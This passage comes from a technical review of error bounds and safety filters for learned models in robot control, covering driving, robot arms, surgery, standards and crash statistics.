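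If ε is large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Designers therefore often let the filter violate the condition and penalise violations heavily in its optimisation, but the proof no longer applies when a violation occurs. Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway.

### Filters that are too bold or too cautious

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters that start from a known error bound. Some evaluate the safety condition at the estimated state and subtract a margin, as in the formula above. Rober and colleagues find that these tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows, partly because some of the margins guarantee safety only for an enlarged version of the safe region or don't adapt to the size of the error.

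Other filters look for one command that is safe for every state within the error bound. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post estimated to be 10 cm left of its path, with an error of up to 20 cm. Steering right avoids the post if it is on the left, but brings the robot closer to it if it is on the right. Only braking is safe in both cases, so the robot stops in front of a post that it could have passed on either side.

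Their own filter is a compromise that assumes the worst state when calculating how h changes without a command, but takes the steering direction from the estimate. The proof shows that the remaining source of error is the difference between the command's effect at the true state and at the estimated one. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate the largest such difference within the error bound. If the command satisfies the filter's condition by at least that amount, the robot meets the true safety condition. If it doesn't, the robot still moves, but without a guarantee at that moment.

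In a further version, a neural network learns to imitate the margin, then trains on simulated runs to shrink it where there is room. This version is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee. Both versions prevented collisions in simulations of a simple planar vehicle and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Rober and colleagues tested only the learned version on hardware, using a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot crossed a field of obstacles despite a drifting position estimate that made it collide when it used a standard filter.

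In a similar hardware test in *ORN-CBF* (2025), model error and sensor noise sometimes pushed h slightly below zero on a real ground robot, and a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. The buffer serves the same purpose as an error bound, but the test doesn't show how large it needs to be in other settings.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests a safety filter on a Go2 robot crossing a slanted ramp with slippery plates, 3 m long and 1 m wide. The filter used 5,000 time steps of data from the same course to characterise the disturbances, and it kept the robot within its limits in four of five runs. Without a filter, or with one that ignored disturbances, the robot consistently slid out of the safe area.

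*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats the model error as an opponent in a game and trains a safety filter against the worst disturbance within fixed limits. On a pendulum, the filter allowed nearly every state from which safety is possible. This design needs no explicit model of the robot, but it still needs the disturbance limits.

### Driving from camera images

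In a car that steers by camera, the learned number is often the car's own position. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume that the car's dynamics are linear and known, and that a trained model reads the position from the image. They bound the error of this reading much as a Lipschitz argument bounds any prediction. At a position a distance D from a training position, the error E is at most

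E ≤ R₀ + S·D,

where R₀ is the largest error at the training positions and S limits how fast the error changes around each of them. This is the weak Lipschitz condition, applied to the error and required only within some radius r.

The circle mentioned above now appears in two lines. A wrong reading pushes the car away from its training positions, and distance from those positions makes the readings worse. Let D₀ be the car's largest distance from the training positions when its readings are perfect, and let G be the farthest that errors of at most 1 m can push it. Then

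D ≤ D₀ + G·E, and therefore E ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀)/(1 − S·G).

This holds as long as S·G is below 1 and the resulting D stays within r. With R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D₀ = 0.5 m and G = 2, the reading is off by at most 0.33 m and the car stays within 1.2 m of its training positions. With G = 4, the limits are 1.0 m and 4.5 m, and with G = 5 there is no limit at all. (The printed theorem has D₀ without the factor S, which makes the limit too small when S is above 1.)

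Designers can influence G, since it depends on the controller. Dean and colleagues make the condition a constraint in the controller's design, so the controller reacts less sharply to what the camera seems to show but follows its course less closely. They also show that the condition is necessary for one class of systems, where some perception error within the slope limit makes the system unstable if S·G is 1 or more.

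Tests of the design used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 800 × 600 pixel images from a dashboard camera. One perception model was a neural network with about 30,000 training points, and another matched each image against about 200 reference images. Over 200 runs for each model, the robust controllers kept the car near the training positions, while two standard controllers drove it away from those positions until perception failed.

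The value of S came from the steepest error slopes among extra samples. Dean and colleagues prove that adding a margin gives a valid limit, but the margin contains a Lipschitz constant that must also be obtained separately. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the controller design than for any particular figure in centimetres.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* replaces the neural network with Nadaraya-Watson regression on raw pixels and uses the probabilistic error bound described earlier. The controller's extra cost compared with perfect perception is guaranteed to be at most the perception error times a number like G, provided that the vehicle stays in the region with dense data.

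Simulations show how control can fail outside the well-sampled region. A drone with a downward camera at a height of 40 m was trained on 2,000 images from circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It then successfully followed an oval with half-widths of 38 and 40 m. On an oval with half-widths of 32 and 40 m, it left the well-sampled region, lost track of its position and became unstable. Its perception recovered briefly, but it did not get back on course.

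The simulated car failed even on a route within the circles it had trained on, because the dashboard view also depends on the car's heading, and the training runs had not covered headings densely. A method that keeps adding to its map while driving completed the same route.

Choosing a perception model by its average accuracy can make such failures worse. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Estimators tuned to minimize mean squared error on the training statistics tend to do badly when the sensor behaves differently in use, and more varied training data make the controller more robust but less accurate under normal conditions.

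These driving studies bound only the error in the car's own position. They don't cover objects the camera misses or what other vehicles will do next. K-DAREK's driving simulation did include other cars, but its bound is hard only under assumptions that nobody can check from data.

### Planning for a robot arm

Knuth and colleagues use the error bound described earlier, here written ε, to plan motions with a learned model. The planner keeps every planned state inside a trusted region around the data, at least ε from its edge. At each step, the controller measures the robot's actual state and picks the command that the model predicts will return the robot to the plan. The robot then ends up within ε of the planned state, and the same argument applies at the next step, so the deviation never exceeds ε.

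This method requires at least as many independent commands as state variables. A robot arm that accepts a speed command for each joint meets this condition, but a car does not. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics and exact measurements of the state.

On a two-dimensional test system with ε = 0.215, feedback reduced the largest deviation per run from an average of 12.8, when the robot followed the planned commands without correction, to 0.099 over 70 plans. The largest deviation in any corrected run was 0.199, just inside the bound.

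Knuth and colleagues tested a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm in MuJoCo, moving it from below a table to above it. They used about 15,300 training points and got a bound of 0.111 in joint space. Over 20 plans the arm never hit the table, and its largest deviation was 0.107. A planner that ignored the error bound made the same arm hit the table.

The largest error in only 20 runs reached 96% of the bound, so a slightly underestimated constant would break the bound. The guarantee depends on three estimated constants, and by the paper's count it holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. The collision check also samples random positions within the tube instead of covering all of it. If the joint angles are in radians, an error of 0.111 in the base joint alone shifts a tool 0.8 m from that joint by about 9 cm, which is far too much for work beside a glass vessel.

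*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* extends the approach to robots with fewer commands than state variables. The controller shrinks deviations from the plan at a rate λ per second, while the model error is at most d₀ on the plan and grows by at most K for each unit of deviation. In simplified form, the deviation then stays below d₀/(λ − K), which is the continuous-time version of the driving formula. If K exceeds λ, the bound on the deviation keeps growing, so the guarantee is useful only for short plans. This appears to be the case for the simulated quadrotor, based on the reported constants, once the effect of the controller's corrections is included.

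The paper compares its error bound with cruder ones on a simulated car and a simulated planar quadrotor, and counts the runs in which the robot left the tube the planner calculated.

| Limit on the model error | Plan stays near the data | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz bound | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any run |
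| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 |
| Local Lipschitz bound | no | 43 | 65 |

Planning with the average training error, the kind of number a test score provides, failed in about one run in six overall. Using the largest training error kept the car safe but made the planner so cautious that it often found no route. The last row shows that even the best bound cannot be relied on where nobody has justified its constant. The method also steered a simulated rope with 22 state variables. None of these tests used a real robot.

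A controller can keep a robot inside a tube around its plan even when the plan is wrong. In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) train a motion plan on demonstrations and add an adaptive controller meant to keep the robot within a fixed distance of the plan despite delays and disturbances. If the learned plan runs through an obstacle, the controller still follows it. They tested the method on handwriting datasets.

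The planner in *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) forces every generated trajectory to respect the limits on states and actions. When the dynamics model is also learned, its errors carry over into the plan, so the robot departs from the planned trajectory and may exceed those limits. Closing this gap again requires a tracking controller and a bound on the model error.

### Surgery

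Little work of this kind exists for surgical robots. Neither of the two retinal injection studies described earlier derives a hard bound on the learned position of the retinal layers. The driving and manipulation studies above build error bounds into the controller, but no surgical study does this for a learned force, deformation or pose.

These assumptions are harder to justify in surgery. Engineers can measure the stiffness of a steel arm once and check it every year, but tissue differs between patients and changes during the operation as the surgeon cuts it. Dense sampling is also impossible, because each measurement of how tissue yields to a needle requires pushing a needle into it.

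A limit on speed may be easier to defend than a limit on stiffness. Suppose a retinal layer never moves faster than 1 mm/s, a scan locates it to within 0.02 mm, and scans arrive ten times a second. The layer can move 0.1 mm between scans, so its position is uncertain by up to 0.12 mm. That bound is useless because the retina is only about 0.25 mm thick. At 50 scans a second, the bound falls to 0.04 mm. The speed limit would have to come from physiology, and a patient's cough would break it. The scan's 0.02 mm error would also need a hard bound, because a neural network finds the layer in the image.

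### Safety without a bound on the prediction

Tosatto and colleagues argue for hard bounds partly because nobody can guarantee a machine's behaviour without a limit on its prediction error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* supports this with an example in which the position estimate is exact everywhere in an interval except at one point, where the estimate is zero. A test at random positions would almost certainly find no error, yet a designer can construct a route on which the system passes through the bad point, leaves the interval and diverges. No level of average accuracy can rule out this failure.

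But the controller in the example relies on the learned number, and not every safeguard does. An arm above a glass vessel can have a mechanical stop that keeps the tool off the glass whatever the sag model predicts. A car can brake whenever its radar measures an object within stopping distance, even if the learned planner expects the road to be clear. The guarantee still needs a bound, but on the strength of the stop or the tolerance of the radar, and engineers know how to test these simple components.

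This works best when a safe fallback exists. Stopping is safe for the arm and usually safe for a slow car, but on a motorway it can cause a crash, and a needle that stops in a moving eye may do as much damage as one that advances. In such cases the machine has to act on its predictions, so the argument for bounding their errors is much stronger.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Tosatto and colleagues demand a hard error bound, but the safety standards ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 do not. ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a perception model misjudging a distance. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, reduce the known dangerous scenarios, and give evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this approach to machine-learned parts of road vehicles, with requirements for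 the data, the model and the argument that connects the evidence to safety. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, which is a structured argument with evidence for every claim.

Numerical targets exist mainly for hardware. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour for the most critical functions. Civil aviation uses a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. Such rates suit parts that fail at random better than a learned model, whose misses cluster.

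Under ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers weigh the probability of harm against its severity. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and separately for patient subgroups. This statistical evidence is closer to conformal prediction than to a hard bound.

A hard bound could still serve as evidence in a safety case, because an assessor can inspect its assumptions. It would support only one claim among many, though, since the safety case must also cover missed obstacles, software faults and people who behave unexpectedly.

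### Test miles and crash records

The alternative is to let the machine run and count. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves this way. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, it must drive

ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

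without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Dean and colleagues, in their 2019 driving paper, warn of the same problem with statistical risk measures, which can take billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

Large commercial fleets have since made it practical to test over more miles, and frequent events need far fewer miles to measure. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads, a driverless fleet with the same rate would have about 30 in ten million miles. If it has 10, its true rate is at most 57% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. The same ten million miles provide almost no information about the death rate, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance. Waymo publishes such comparisons for its own fleet. Their weak points are the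 choice of comparable human drivers and the fact that older software drove many of the miles.

A crash record includes everything that goes wrong on the road, whether or not an engineer thought of it. For example, Waymo's vehicles collided twice with the same towed pickup truck. A hard bound that assumed vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face would also have been wrong, because it would have excluded the truck's real path. The collisions showed that this assumption can fail, which no calculation would have revealed.

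But the driving record revealed the fault only after the cars had hit the truck. It also averages over all miles, so a low crash rate can hide a situation in which the car fails every time. A hard bound applies to each input, including inputs that no car has met, and engineers can calculate it before the first drive. After a software update, they can recalculate the bound in hours, when the new version has no driving record yet.

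Robots used in small numbers can't build up a useful safety record. If a surgical robot completes 2,000 operations without an injury, its makers can conclude with 95% confidence only that injuries occur in fewer than about one operation in 670. For rarer harms, they have to rely on physical limits, the surgeon's supervision or a bound whose assumptions they can check for each patient.
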